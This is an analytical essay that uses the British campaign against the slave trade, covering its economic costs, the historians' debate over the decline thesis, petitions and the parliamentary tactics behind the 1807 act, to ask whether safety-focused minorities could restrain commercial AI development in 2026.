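# Can committed moral minorities override commercial incentives in AI development?

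## What a moral minority is and what it is up against

In March 1807 the British Parliament made it illegal for British subjects to buy, transport or sell enslaved Africans. Britain was then the world's leading slave-trading nation. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar, a crop that depended on slave labour. Both shares were rising. West Indian sugar alone was worth about 4 percent of Britain's national income. Royal Museums Greenwich estimates that British and British colonial ships bought 3,415,500 Africans between 1662 and 1807, of whom about 450,000 did not survive the crossing.

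After 1807 the Royal Navy began to hunt slave ships. The historian James Walvin, in *Abolishing the slave trade*, treats this as an astonishing reversal, and it is still hard to explain. After twenty years, a small group had won its campaign against a business that many powerful people wanted to keep.

The case interests people who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) because they too are few, and the companies they want to slow or stop expect to make a great deal of money.

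### Four terms

A committed minority is a small group that holds to a moral aim even against its own interests and will not trade it for other gains. The Quakers, a Protestant sect, are the obvious example. Gloucestershire County Council's *The Quakers* puts their number in late eighteenth-century Britain at about 20,000. The 1801 census counted some 10.5 million people in Great Britain, so roughly one in five hundred was a Quaker. Yet Quakers supplied nine of the twelve founders of the committee that led the campaign against the slave trade. One of the other three, Thomas Clarkson, was preparing to become a clergyman when he won a university essay prize on the lawfulness of slavery in 1785. According to UK Parliament's *The abolitionists*, he gave up his church career within a year to work on the cause full time.

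The refusal to trade matters in bargaining because a government can buy off a group that will accept a tax cut instead of what it asked for, but not a group that wants only one thing.

The cost matters too, because it separates moral action from self-interest presented as morality. Kaufmann and Pape's definition of costly moral action by a state includes a similar test. The policy must, on balance, hurt the material interests of the state's own citizens, and its strongest supporters must bear some of the damage. If a small group shifted the whole cost onto others, or made money from the policy, Kaufmann and Pape would call that a hijacking of the state. British abolitionists pass the test because most of the movement's core came from the urban middle class, who paid more for sugar like everyone else, and British merchants lost business in Africa and the West Indies.

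The test is harder to apply to someone who fears AI and owns shares in an AI company. They may give up some income by slowing the company down and still end up rich. The relevant evidence is what they turned down when their aim conflicted with making money.

Commercial incentive is the profit that a firm, its investors and its staff expect from continuing a practice. A company that loses money today can therefore have a very strong commercial incentive if it expects large profits later.

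Competitive pressure is the loss an actor expects if it holds back and its rivals do not. A sugar planter with no rivals would have had a commercial incentive to use slave labour but no competitive pressure to do so. The two call for different remedies. Parliament banned the slave trade for every British merchant at once, so a scrupulous Liverpool shipowner no longer had to fear losing business to a less scrupulous one in Bristol. But the ban did not apply to shipowners in France or Spain. Leakage is the share of a restrained activity that moves to rivals instead of stopping. Because of it, a campaign can win completely at home and still fail to achieve much of what it wanted.

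Overriding a commercial incentive means slowing, restricting or ending a practice that those who profit from it still want to continue. If slave traders were leaving the business anyway, the abolitionists did not override a commercial incentive.

### Delaying, restricting and ending

Campaigns succeed to different degrees. They can delay a practice, limit its scale or how it is done, or end it.

Britain restricted the slave trade long before abolishing it in 1807. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the British Slave Trade* describes how the Prime Minister commissioned a report on the trade in 1788, and the debates that followed led to a law limiting the number of Africans carried to the West Indies. Yet Britain's share of the trade was still rising in the years before 1807. An observer in 1800 who took the law as proof that the abolitionists were winning would have badly misjudged the state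 of the trade.

It also matters which practice has ended. The ban of 1807 applied to the slave trade, but slavery itself continued, and an estimated 700,000 people were still enslaved in the British West Indies when the ban came into force (Baker, 2024, *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*). The abolitionists had accepted this deliberately. They faced the West India Interest, a lobby that regarded any attack on slavery as an attack on property, and they expected that ending the trade would improve conditions on the plantations and gradually lead to freedom. By 1823 they had realised that conditions had not improved, and they began campaigning again.

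All three grades have counterparts in AI. Releasing a model six months later than a company could have is a delay. A law that requires outside testing before release, or forbids certain uses, is a restriction. A ban on building systems above some level of ability would end a practice, at least where governments enforced it. People on every side of the AI debate confuse these grades. A company's decision to hold a model back for a few months is decent evidence that delay is possible, but very weak evidence that anybody could make the company stop.

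A lower grade of success, such as delay, can still be valuable. Postponing abolition by a year meant another year of slave voyages, but postponing a dangerous AI system by a year might help a lot, though only if researchers used the time to learn how to control it.

### From 1787 to 1867

The main dates are these:

- 1787: On 22 May twelve men found the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London.
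- 1807: The Act for the Abolition of the Slave Trade becomes law on 25 March, eighteen years after William Wilberforce, the cause's leader in the House of Commons, first moved for abolition.
- 1833: The Slavery Abolition Act receives royal assent on 28 August. Slave-owners get £20 million in compensation, equal to 40 percent of that year's government spending, and the people they had enslaved get nothing. Children under six go free. Adults must go on working unpaid for their former owners for up to six years, under a system with the name of "apprenticeship".
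- 1838: Apprenticeship ends in the British West Indies on 1 August.
- 1867: Cuba, the last of the big importers, enforces its own ban on new captives, under British coercion.

Kaufmann and Pape take 1867 as the end of the Atlantic slave trade, but the last voyage was probably later. *Transatlantic slavery continued for years after 1867, historian finds* (Alberge, 2024) reports Hannah Durkin's evidence of slave ships landing in Cuba in 1872.

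Even if we use the earlier date, ending the slave trade took eighty years. It took twenty years to get Britain to stop its own trade and sixty more to get everyone else to stop.

### Frontier AI in late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose parent company is Alphabet; Meta; and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, and they own many of the data centres that run other companies' models. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with the American ones and answer to a different government.

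Five companies expect their capital spending for 2026 to total as much as $828 billion, much of it for data centres and chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion. The total is between 2 and 3 percent of annual American output, which is a little over $30 trillion. West Indian sugar was on a similar scale, at 4 percent of Britain's national income, although the comparison is loose because the sugar figure counts production and the 2026 figure counts investment.

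A larger difference is that the slave trade and the sugar colonies were already profitable, whereas much of the money in AI is a bet on future profits. Four of those five companies spent more cash in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in.

Anthropic's position shows how such a bet can limit a company's choices. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that the offering raised $81 billion, more than any before it. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. Yet Anthropic does not make a profit by standard accounting rules, and Ortutay reports that its leases and other deals oblige it to pay $900 billion over several years for computing power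 and infrastructure, with $70 billion of that due within twelve months. Unless Anthropic can renegotiate, it will owe this money even if its staff decide that the next model is too dangerous to sell.

OpenAI's autumn gives some idea of the competitive pressure inside an AI company. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* account in which unnamed sources blame stalled sales largely on the disappointing debut of one model, GPT-6.2. Annualised revenue, a projection of a full year's sales from recent ones, stood at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its last quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Two flat months are limited evidence, and the sources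 may have had their own reasons to talk. Still, the story would not have encouraged an executive at a rival company to slow down.

The other side consists of safety-focused actors: founders, staff, researchers, campaigners, funders and officials who give reducing severe AI risk priority over speed or profit. They worry about risks such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. Some work inside the companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, largely because they wanted a developer that took such risks more seriously, and other leading developers also employ safety researchers. Outside the companies, organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, PauseAI organises protests, and the funder Coefficient Giving pays for a good deal of safety research. The British government's AI Security Institute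 also tests models.

They disagree about what they want. Some want to build frontier AI carefully. They argue that somebody will build it anyway, so it is better to have cautious people among the leaders, where they can study the strongest models, set standards that competitors may copy and speak to governments with some authority. Others want to stop. They argue that nobody knows how to make far more capable systems safe, and that a cautious company at the frontier adds to the competitive pressure while its good reputation makes the whole race look respectable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, want an international halt. Many people fall in between, such as those who would want their own company to stop if all the others did.

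The abolitionists also disagreed among themselves. In the early 1830s, as Baker recounts, younger campaigners lost patience with gradual emancipation and demanded it at once. But they were arguing about pace, and all of them stood outside the slave trade. The London committee never ran its own slave ships to set a better standard, whereas some of the most prominent safety-focused people in AI have built AI companies for much the same reason. This makes it harder to say what "winning" would mean for them. If a cautious company leads the market, those who want to build carefully will count it as a success, but those who want to stop may count it as a defeat.

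### Two questions

Whether abolition offers any guide to AI depends first on whether it went against Britain's economic interest. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain abolished the slave trade and slavery because they were losing their economic value, a view now called the decline thesis. If it is right, economic interest already favored abolition, and people who hope to restrain a booming industry can learn little from the abolitionists. Kaufmann and Pape call the thesis discredited, and estimate that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years.

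Historians disagree about the causes of abolition, and James Walvin, Nicholas Radburn, Gelien Matthews and Katie Donington gave noticeably different answers in *History Today*. Walvin thinks the economic explanation has become the consensus and neglects a deep change in British feeling about cruelty. Radburn calls the slave system of 1787 thriving and profitable, with British traders shipping about 50,000 Africans a year, but adds that Britain's growing trade with India made the Caribbean easier to give up. Matthews stresses the revolts of enslaved people, which made slavery look dangerous to keep. Donington points out that profits varied by colony, with exhausted soil hurting Jamaica while British Guiana made good money up to the end.

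Even if abolition did go against economic interest, the conditions that let the abolitionists win may not exist in AI. Parliament could bind every British trader at once, the navy could pursue foreign ones, and the abolitionists had decades to work. They could also describe harm that was already happening, on ships that people could visit in British ports. Most of the harm that safety-focused people in AI fear has not happened yet, and they do not know how much time they have.

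## What abolition cost Britain

In *Capitalism and Slavery*, Eric Williams argued for the decline thesis and also claimed that profits from slavery paid for much of Britain's Industrial Revolution. People often conflate the two arguments, but a historian can accept either and reject the other. Only the decline thesis bears directly on what Britain gave up.

### The decline thesis and *Econocide*

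Williams dated the decline from the American War of Independence, which cut the sugar islands off from the mainland farms that helped feed them. In Jamaica about 15,000 enslaved people died of famine between 1780 and 1787. David Brion Davis, a historian of slavery, summarised the rest of the account in The New York Review of Books. The colonies had worn-out soil, heavy debts and inefficient labour, and they depended on laws that reserved the British market for them. Protected from competition, planters grew too much sugar. British capitalists, meanwhile, were turning towards free trade and had less and less reason to support the planters. Williams admired the abolitionists as propagandists but thought economics had decided the outcome. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition", he wrote, and in 1833 it demanded emancipation.

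The best-known reply to Williams is Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977, second edition 2010), whose title means economic suicide. Drescher used statistics on Britain's overseas trade, a measure Williams had also used. Trade between Britain and its West Indian colonies grew sharply in both directions from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of all British overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–07, the period that ended with abolition, and its long decline began only well after Parliament had cut off the supply of captives.

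Production figures also support this. Kaufmann and Pape, drawing partly on Drescher, report that sugar output reached a record 310,000 tons in 1805. In the 1790s the slave economies of the Americas imported 771,000 captives, just below the previous decade's record. Britain could also have expanded onto rich uncultivated land in Jamaica and its new colonies of Trinidad and Demerara, and its navy could have given it a near-monopoly of the slave trade.

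Davis thought that Drescher had refuted a vital part of Williams's case, but that neither Drescher nor his supporters had explained why so many people at the time believed the West Indies were in decline. Davis suggested that the troubles of small old colonies such as Barbados had perhaps shaped the popular picture more than the boom on the frontier had. Trade totals are also an incomplete measure because they show the volume of business rather than the profit, and a planter can ship more sugar every year and still go bankrupt.

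### The sugar glut

Ryden reopened this debate in *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2001) by questioning the London sugar prices that Williams and Drescher had both used. Those prices include the cost of getting the sugar to London. War raised that cost sharply, because merchant ships needed more guns and bigger crews and had to wait for convoys. Britain was at war for most of the period from 1793 to 1807, and heavy government borrowing pushed up prices in general. The London price could therefore rise while planters received less.

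Ryden used Jamaican archives to find the prices buyers paid for sugar on the island. Local law required managers of absentee owners' estates to swear each year to what the estate had produced, and some also recorded local sales. Most of the prices come from one parish, Westmoreland, so the sample is thin. Adjusted for inflation, they fell by 10.5 shillings per hundredweight (about 50 kilograms), or more than 40 percent, between 1795 and 1807. The revolution in Haiti, previously the largest sugar producer, had briefly driven prices up. Planters elsewhere expanded to replace its output, and from about 1799 they faced a glut.

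The sugar glut could have made the 1807 vote easier to win. It weakened the planters, who could now claim less convincingly that they were vital to the nation's wealth. It also gave politicians a respectable economic argument, since planters with too much sugar hardly needed more captives to grow more of it. Lord Grenville, the Prime Minister, used this argument in the House of Lords, which had been harder to win over than the Commons.

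The glut probably did help the bill pass, but that is not enough to support the decline thesis. Ryden himself accepts that a falling price does not prove that estates had stopped being viable, and that trade with the West Indies was at its peak in 1807. His findings look more like evidence of a slump than of a terminal decline. A government that only wanted to relieve a slump could have limited imports of captives for a few years and lifted the limit when prices recovered. Parliament banned the trade for good, and kept the ban through decades of rising world demand for sugar. The planters' lobby did not treat abolition as a rescue either, and opposed the bill to the end. The glut may explain why the bill passed in 1807 and not several years later, but it is a poor explanation of the policy itself.

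### Britain's falling share of the sugar market

In most of the Caribbean more enslaved people died each year than were born, so planters depended on new captives. Between 1807 and 1834 the enslaved population fell by 10.8 percent in Jamaica and by 25.3 percent in the new sugar colonies, which had the best land. Kaufmann and Pape report that sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter in the thirty-five years after abolition, while rival producers that still relied on slavery more than tripled theirs. By 1850 British colonies grew 15 percent of the world's sugar, down from 55 percent before abolition.

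Most of that fall came from growth elsewhere. If British output had shrunk by a quarter while everyone else's stayed the same, the British share would have dropped only to about 48 percent. British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil combined until Parliament abolished slavery itself. The worst of the supply crisis came after 1838, when apprenticeship ended and many freed people refused to go on working under plantation discipline. Absell (2025), in *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846*, reports that West Indian supply contracted by an average of 26 percent between 1838 and 1850.

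The lost market share is good evidence that abolition hurt the British sugar industry, but little evidence of how much poorer it made Britain, because the people and money that left sugar went to other uses.

### The bill, item by item

Kaufmann and Pape tried to estimate the total loss. Their table, below, lists eight items, each as a yearly average for 1808–67. The right-hand column, added for this report, shows which way each figure probably needs correcting.

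| Source of loss | Percent of national income | Likely correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppression effort, including diplomatic, legal and naval costs | 0.05 | Little or none |
| Emancipation indemnity to planters | 0.09 | Down: largely a transfer |
| Lost customs revenues | 0.08 | Down: partly a transfer |
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 | Down: ships and capital found other uses |
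| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 | Down: same reason |
| Reduced exports to British West Indies | 0.54 | Down: same reason |
| Sugar-carrying trade | 0.23 | Down: same reason |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 | Down: partly a transfer |
| **Total as published** | **1.78** | |
| **Actual sum of the eight items** | **1.95** | |

The published total differs from the sum of the items above it by 0.17 points, exactly the figure given for reduced exports to West Africa. The mismatch is in the journal's own typeset table, so it is not a later copying error. Kaufmann and Pape may have left the exports line out because they counted it in the slave-trade line, which already includes supplies to slave traders, but this is a guess. They cite "Kaufmann and Pape 1999" as the table's source, but their reference list has no such entry, so readers cannot trace the calculation.

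Either total fits their description of the cost as nearly 2 percent, and the breakdown matters more than the difference between the totals. Suppression, compensation and lost customs revenue together come to 0.22 percentage points, about a ninth of the sum. Lost trade accounts for 1.49 points and higher sugar prices for the other 0.24.

The government's part of the cost can be roughly checked. Kaufmann and Pape put the national debt in 1833 at £800 million, or about 225 percent of national income, which implies an income of about £355 million. The £20 million paid to slave-owners was 5.6 percent of that, or 0.09 percent a year when spread over sixty years, which matches the table. The economic historian David Eltis estimated that Britain spent some £12 million on suppressing the foreign slave trade between 1816 and 1865. Measured against the same income and spread over the same sixty years,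 this is a little over 0.05 percent a year. These two lines of the table look sound as records of government spending. The trade lines, which are much larger, cannot be checked this way.

The table also covers more than the cost of suppressing the slave trade, which is how its title describes it. It combines the costs of leaving the trade, freeing enslaved people in Britain's own colonies and pursuing foreign slavers. The headline figure is more than thirty times what Britain spent on fighting the slave trade.

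### Lost sales and lost income

Suppose a Manchester manufacturer sells £1,000 worth of cloth a year to slave traders, and in 1808 the orders stop. Britain's income falls by less than the £1,000 he loses in sales. Say £300 of the money went on imported cotton, which he no longer needs to buy. The other £700 paid wages, rent and profit, and the weavers, the building and the capital are still there. If they eventually earn £650 a year making cloth for other customers, the lasting loss is £50 a year, in addition to the income lost while they looked for those customers.

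The same goes for ships that carried captives or sugar and for the merchants who financed them. The table does not make clear whether its slave-trade line counts profits or sales, but even a lost profit is a lasting loss only to the extent that the capital earns less elsewhere. It may not have earned much less. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023) describes a prominent line of research holding that profits in the slave trade were no higher than in other businesses.

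So the trade lines need a large reduction, though nobody can read the right size off the table. Let *f* be the fraction of the 1.49 points that Britain really lost after people and capital had moved. Leave out compensation for the moment and keep the other lines as they are. The yearly cost, as a percentage of national income, is then:

cost = 0.37 + 1.49 × *f*

The cost is about 1.1 percent if *f* is one half, about 0.7 percent if it is one fifth, and about 0.5 percent if it is one tenth. These values are illustrations, not estimates. In 1808 *f* may have been high, since Napoleon had closed much of Europe to British goods and new customers were scarce. Over sixty years of rapid industrial growth, it should have been low. Averaging the lost slave trade over sixty years also assumes that Britain would otherwise have kept trading in captives until 1867, which is far from certain.

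Parliament compensated slave owners because it could not otherwise have passed emancipation, and British taxpayers provided the money. Where the owner lived in Britain, as many did, this was a transfer from one group of Britons to another and left the country's total income about the same. Only the money that went to owners overseas was a loss to Britain itself. Lost customs revenue was also partly a transfer, since people kept some of the duty that the Treasury failed to collect.

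Some corrections would raise the total. Owners in Britain lost income they had expected from forced labour, and the table has no line for plantation profits, though the indemnity could arguably count as a rough stand-in for that loss. The table also leaves out higher prices for coffee and cotton, the hostility that British merchants met in Cuba and Brazil, and the deaths of British sailors. The omitted items would add an amount that is hard to guess, but they would have to be very large to offset the reduction in the trade lines.

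### Dearer sugar

The last line in the table is the cost ordinary people would have noticed. After emancipation, Britain kept out sugar grown by enslaved people in Cuba and Brazil by taxing it heavily. Absell calculates that between 1834 and 1846 the duty on foreign sugar averaged 288 percent of its price, against 72 percent for sugar from the colonies. Kaufmann and Pape put the cost to consumers at £5 million to £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. That was about 1.5 percent of 1833 national income. Spread over sixty years, the cost is slightly more than the 0.24 percent in the table, so nearly all of that figure probably comes from these years.

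The duties were meant to protect colonial planters as well as to oppose slavery. Parliament had favoured colonial goods since long before abolition, and in 1840 it still gave a preference to more than 80 colonial products. Emancipation made the sugar preference far more expensive, because colonial supply shrank and the price rose to a twenty-year high. But some of the cost of the duties was due to protection for planters, who received part of the higher price.

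Absell estimated the value of the duties by studying their removal. The Sugar Act of 1846 cut the duty on foreign sugar from 63 shillings per hundredweight to 21, and later reductions brought it level with the colonial duty in 1854. Using monthly prices and import volumes for ten sugar-producing countries and colonies, he estimates that the Act brought consumers a gain equal to 31 to 43 percent of their previous consumption. But the net effect on the British economy was close to zero, between a loss of 0.15 percentage points and a gain of 0.05, because losses on trade with the West Indies offset the gains from cheaper foreign sugar.

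This suggests that much of the sugar line was a transfer from people who bought sugar to people who grew it. But Absell also estimates the deadweight loss, which is the value a tax destroys by stopping purchases that would have benefited both sides. He finds that the Act reduced this loss by an amount equal to 29 to 41 percent of the value of sugar imports. His two methods rest on different assumptions, and the net figure shifts a good deal when he changes them. The 0.24 is probably too high, but replacing it with zero would be rash.

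### Past gains from slavery

None of this settles how much slavery had contributed to British wealth. Heblich and colleagues estimate that by 1833 it had raised national income by 3.5 percent, or about a decade's growth at the time. They used the compensation records to locate slave-owners, then looked for differences in slavery wealth that had arisen by chance. Bad weather lengthened some Atlantic voyages. Water ran out, disease spread and more captives died, and the traders responsible made less money and were less likely to stay in the business. Places whose slave-trading families had been luckier with the weather held more slavery wealth by 1833. They also had more cotton mills and fewer people working in farming.

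To estimate a national figure from these local differences, Heblich and colleagues built a model in which owners invest part of their slavery wealth close to home. In the model, owners of capital gain 11 percent and workers about 3 percent, while landowners lose a little. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, in *Slavery, Capitalism and the Industrial Revolution* (2023), also treat slavery as pivotal to British industrialisation, though not its only cause, and stress its effects on credit, insurance and banking as well as on factories. Other economic historians, including David Eltis and Stanley Engerman, deny that slavery caused the Industrial Revolution.

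Whoever is right, how much slavery enriched Britain is a different question from how much abolition cost. Even if slavery did a great deal to make Britain rich, giving it up could have cost little, because much of the wealth had already moved into other things. A Liverpool merchant who had put the profits of his slave voyages into a cotton mill in 1790 still owned the mill in 1808. Abolition could also have been expensive even if slavery had contributed little to industry, if many people still lived off it. The 3.5 percent figure compares Britain in 1833 with a Britain that had never taken part in slavery. Emancipation put some of that at risk, namely the income from plantations that were still running, but it could not undo two centuries of investment.

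The same research helps show the size of the commercial interests that abolitionists faced at each stage. Heblich and colleagues cite estimates that profits from trading in slaves came to around 0.5 percent of national income, and profits from owning them to around 5 percent. In 1807, Parliament banned the smaller business and left the larger one legal, but cut off its supply of new labour.

### How secure the claims are

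It is fairly certain that abolition had a net economic cost for Britain. Merchants and planters kept buying captives until the law stopped them, which they probably would not have done if something else had been more profitable. Kaufmann and Pape looked for offsetting benefits and found almost none. Some abolitionists had promised that trade with Africa in other goods would grow, but it did not. The main reason for doubt is a 1974 calculation by Robert Thomas and Richard Bean, who concluded that Britain as a whole made no profit from its sugar plantations. If they were right, a shrinking plantation economy was no great loss. Drescher disputes their conclusion, and even if it is correct, the government still spent money suppressing the slave trade and consumers still paid more for sugar.

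The size of the cost is much less certain. "Nearly 2 percent of national income" probably measures the business that abolition disrupted, and the income lost was probably much less. A loss of between half a percent and one percent a year seems more plausible, though the evidence does not allow a proper estimate. Even half a percent would be a lot for a moral cause. Kaufmann and Pape report that rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national income in untied aid (aid that recipients need not spend on the donor's goods) between 1975 and 1996.

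Some people in Britain plainly knew at the time that abolition would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade, though they acknowledged that they expected to lose exports to Africa. Signing a petition is easy, but this one went against its signers' own trade. Kaufmann and Pape also point to Liverpool, the centre of the slave trade, which in 1806 replaced Banastre Tarleton, a famous defender of the planters, with a supporter of abolition. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because Tarleton won the seat back the following year.

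In 1807, people knew only part of what abolition would cost. The campaign's leaders usually played down the cost of each new step, and they expected other countries to follow Britain's example quickly. Many later also expected free workers to grow sugar as cheaply as enslaved ones. Opponents publicized the costs energetically, so everyone must have known there would be some, but few can have foreseen that they would last sixty years.

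By 1833 the cost was much harder to underestimate. Parliament was already struggling with its debts when it voted the £20 million in compensation, and forecasts suggested that paying it off would require a 4 percent rise in all taxes for ten years. The sugar duties then kept the cost in view for another decade. In 1841 the Commons defeated a motion to equalise them. When the question returned in 1846, opponents of equalisation reminded the House that the country had already sacrificed the £20 million and a further £24 million in dearer sugar. Lord George Bentinck, who led the defence of the duties, insisted that almost everyone in England would cheerfully pay an extra penny a pound to keep slave-grown sugar out. He was also defending the planters, and the House was not persuaded. Some members argued that free labour would beat slavery in open competition, and others accepted more slavery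 abroad in exchange for cheap sugar at home. The Act passed by 265 votes to 135. Absell estimates that 57 percent of British consumers' gains from it came from the slave economies of Cuba and Brazil.

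## How the British abolitionists won in Parliament

Few members of Parliament felt strongly about the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape report that before 1806, William Wilberforce could count on about thirty committed members of the House of Commons and a handful of bishops in the House of Lords. Opponents mocked them as "the Saints". The dependable core of the West India Interest was about the same size, with between twenty and thirty-six members. Both groups needed votes from the hundreds of members in between.

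The planters had the easier job, because they only had to prevent change. Many uncommitted members were landowners who disliked any interference with property. The Tories, the more conservative of the two main parties, governed for all but a year and a half between 1784 and 1830 and dominated the Lords. An abolition bill could therefore pass only if a good number of conservatives tolerated it.

The abolitionists chose their public faces with this in mind. Dissenters, meaning Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, supplied nearly all the money and organisation. But many people associated Dissenters with radical causes, so Anglicans led the campaign in public. Wilberforce also had the ear of the Prime Minister, William Pitt, who encouraged him to raise the matter in Parliament, according to UK Parliament's *The first parliamentary debates*. (Kaufmann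 and Pape call Wilberforce an Anglican minister, but he was a layman.)

### Petitions

Most of the campaign's supporters could not vote, but they could sign petitions. The largest drives were these:

| Year | Demand | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1788 | End the British slave trade | 102 petitions, probably more than 60,000 signatures |
| 1791–92 | End the British slave trade | 519 petitions, about 390,000 signatures |
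| 1814 | Press other countries to end their slave trades | 750,000 signatures |
| 1833 | Free everyone enslaved in British colonies | 5,020 petitions, nearly 1.5 million signatures |

These are Kaufmann and Pape's figures. UK Parliament's *The history of petitions* gives more than 100,000 signatures for 1788, so the early totals are rough.

Almost a fifth of adult men signed the petitions of 1792. People noticed at the time that more men had signed than had voted for the Parliament that received the petitions, which was awkward for a House of Commons that claimed to speak for the country. Petitions long remained the main way for most people to address the Commons. According to PSA Parliaments (2023), registered voters did not begin to outnumber the signatures it received each year until the later 1880s.

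Petitions could get a subject debated but were not enough to pass a bill. On 2 April 1792, after the petitions had arrived, Wilberforce moved for immediate abolition. The home secretary, Henry Dundas, inserted the word "gradually" (Mullen, 2021, *Henry Dundas*). The Commons passed the weakened motion, but the Lords postponed the question.

### The saintly logroll

In an ordinary logroll, politicians swap votes, as when one member backs another's canal in return for support for his own harbour. The Saints came from both parties and agreed on little except slavery, so a minister who gave them abolition could not count on their votes for his budget. He also could not get them to drop abolition by offering something else, because there was nothing else they all wanted. Granting abolition could gain him only credit with the public. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of deal a saintly logroll.

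Religion helps explain why the Saints held out. Many Dissenters and evangelical Anglicans believed that God punished nations as well as individuals, and that the loss of the American colonies had been a warning. They also linked slavery to corruption at home, where the aristocracy and the established Church shut Dissenters out of universities and many public offices. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the abolitionists accepted large sacrifices mainly for the moral good of their own country. Much of the evidence for this comes from sermons, pamphlets and speeches, which reflect what abolitionists thought would persuade people as well as what they believed.

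The larger factions all had a use for abolition. Moderate Tories could show that Parliament listened to the country, and could separate respectable reformers from radicals. Pitt warned in 1795 that blocking every reform indefinitely risked an explosion. Abolition was the least disruptive reform available. Tory families would have lost seats if more men could vote, and the king opposed political rights for Catholics. Ending the slave trade would hurt some merchants and planters but would not change how Britain was governed. The Whigs, the rival aristocratic party, wanted several reforms and found that abolition met the least resistance. Moderates in the two parties might have made a deal with each other instead, but during the wars with France neither side trusted the other to keep it.

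Kaufmann and Pape expect such deals when three conditions hold: the people in power feel insecure, the cause would make them look better without threatening their position, and the moral group can work with more than one party. They illustrate the last condition with the American anti-abortion movement, which they think comes closest to the abolitionists in commitment and numbers but is at one end of the political spectrum. To have the same leverage as the abolitionists, the movement would have to be easier for Democrats to deal with than moderate Republicans are.

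The Saints did compromise. They left slavery itself alone for decades and later accepted terms that many of them hated. They were willing to settle for part of what they wanted, or to wait for it, but not to trade it for something else.

### Why nothing passed from 1793 to 1805

Early in 1793 France executed its king and went to war with Britain, and British conservatives began to see every reform as a step towards revolution. Abolition became suspect because all republicans supported it, even though few abolitionists were republicans. A pamphlet had already accused Wilberforce and Clarkson of being Jacobins, the most feared French radicals. Then France freed the slaves in its colonies. French officials freed people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, in 1793, which is the date Kaufmann and Pape give, but the general abolition came in February 1794.

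Pitt's government banned meetings of more than fifty people, opened letters and arrested the leaders of reform groups. It left religious organisations alone, so the abolitionists' network survived. Pitt let Wilberforce introduce bill after bill and even voted for them, but he never made abolition government policy. UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade* counts the bill that failed in 1805 as the eleventh in fifteen years.

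Some of the failures were close. Kaufmann and Pape list 1804 among the defeats in the Commons, but Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* reports that the Commons passed that year's bill by 69 votes to 36 and that it failed in the Lords. Only 105 of the more than 650 MPs had voted.

These years are a problem for the theory of the saintly logroll, which predicts that frightened rulers will bargain with a moral minority. Britain's rulers refused to bargain when they were most frightened. Kaufmann and Pape could reply that abolition was too closely associated with France to improve anyone's reputation. That is reasonable, but it means that fear of wider reform can help or hurt a moral cause, depending on whom the public associates with the cause. Kaufmann and Pape acknowledge that they built the theory from this one case, so the case cannot also test it.

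### How abolition passed in 1807

By 1806 abolition was less closely associated with France. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, so abolition now let Britain look better than the French. The naval victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had made Britain and its empire safer. In January 1806 Pitt died, and a coalition took office under Lord Grenville. Grenville and the coalition's dominant figure, the Whig leader Charles James Fox, both wanted abolition.

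The abolitionists began with part of the slave trade. A bill of 1806 stopped British traders from supplying captives to foreign colonies and to territory captured in the war. The Attorney-General introduced it as a government measure, arguing that Britain should not strengthen its rivals, while Wilberforce and his allies kept quiet. Established British planters had reason to support the bill because it hurt their competitors, and British Heritage's *William Wilberforce* reports that the abolitionists secured their votes. Yet Discovering Bristol estimates that the bill ended between two-thirds and three-quarters of the British slave trade.

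Accounts differ on whether this was a trick. UK Parliament describes a clever strategy that opponents saw through only at the third reading, while Kaufmann and Pape call the economic argument a thin pretence that fooled nobody. When a critic in the Lords accused Grenville of smuggling in abolition, he replied that he would be glad if it were true. Either way, the bill set the planters' interests against those of the slave merchants, who lost most of their business before the final vote on abolition.

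On 10 June 1806 Fox moved a resolution towards total abolition, which African Business' *Slavery British MPs in their own words* (2011) reprints. He died that September, and an election in November strengthened his party. Grenville introduced the main bill first in the Lords, where earlier bills had failed, and won the second reading by 100 votes to 34. The Commons approved it on 23 February 1807 by 283 to 16. Only about thirty MPs were Saints, so most of the 283 had previously been uncommitted.

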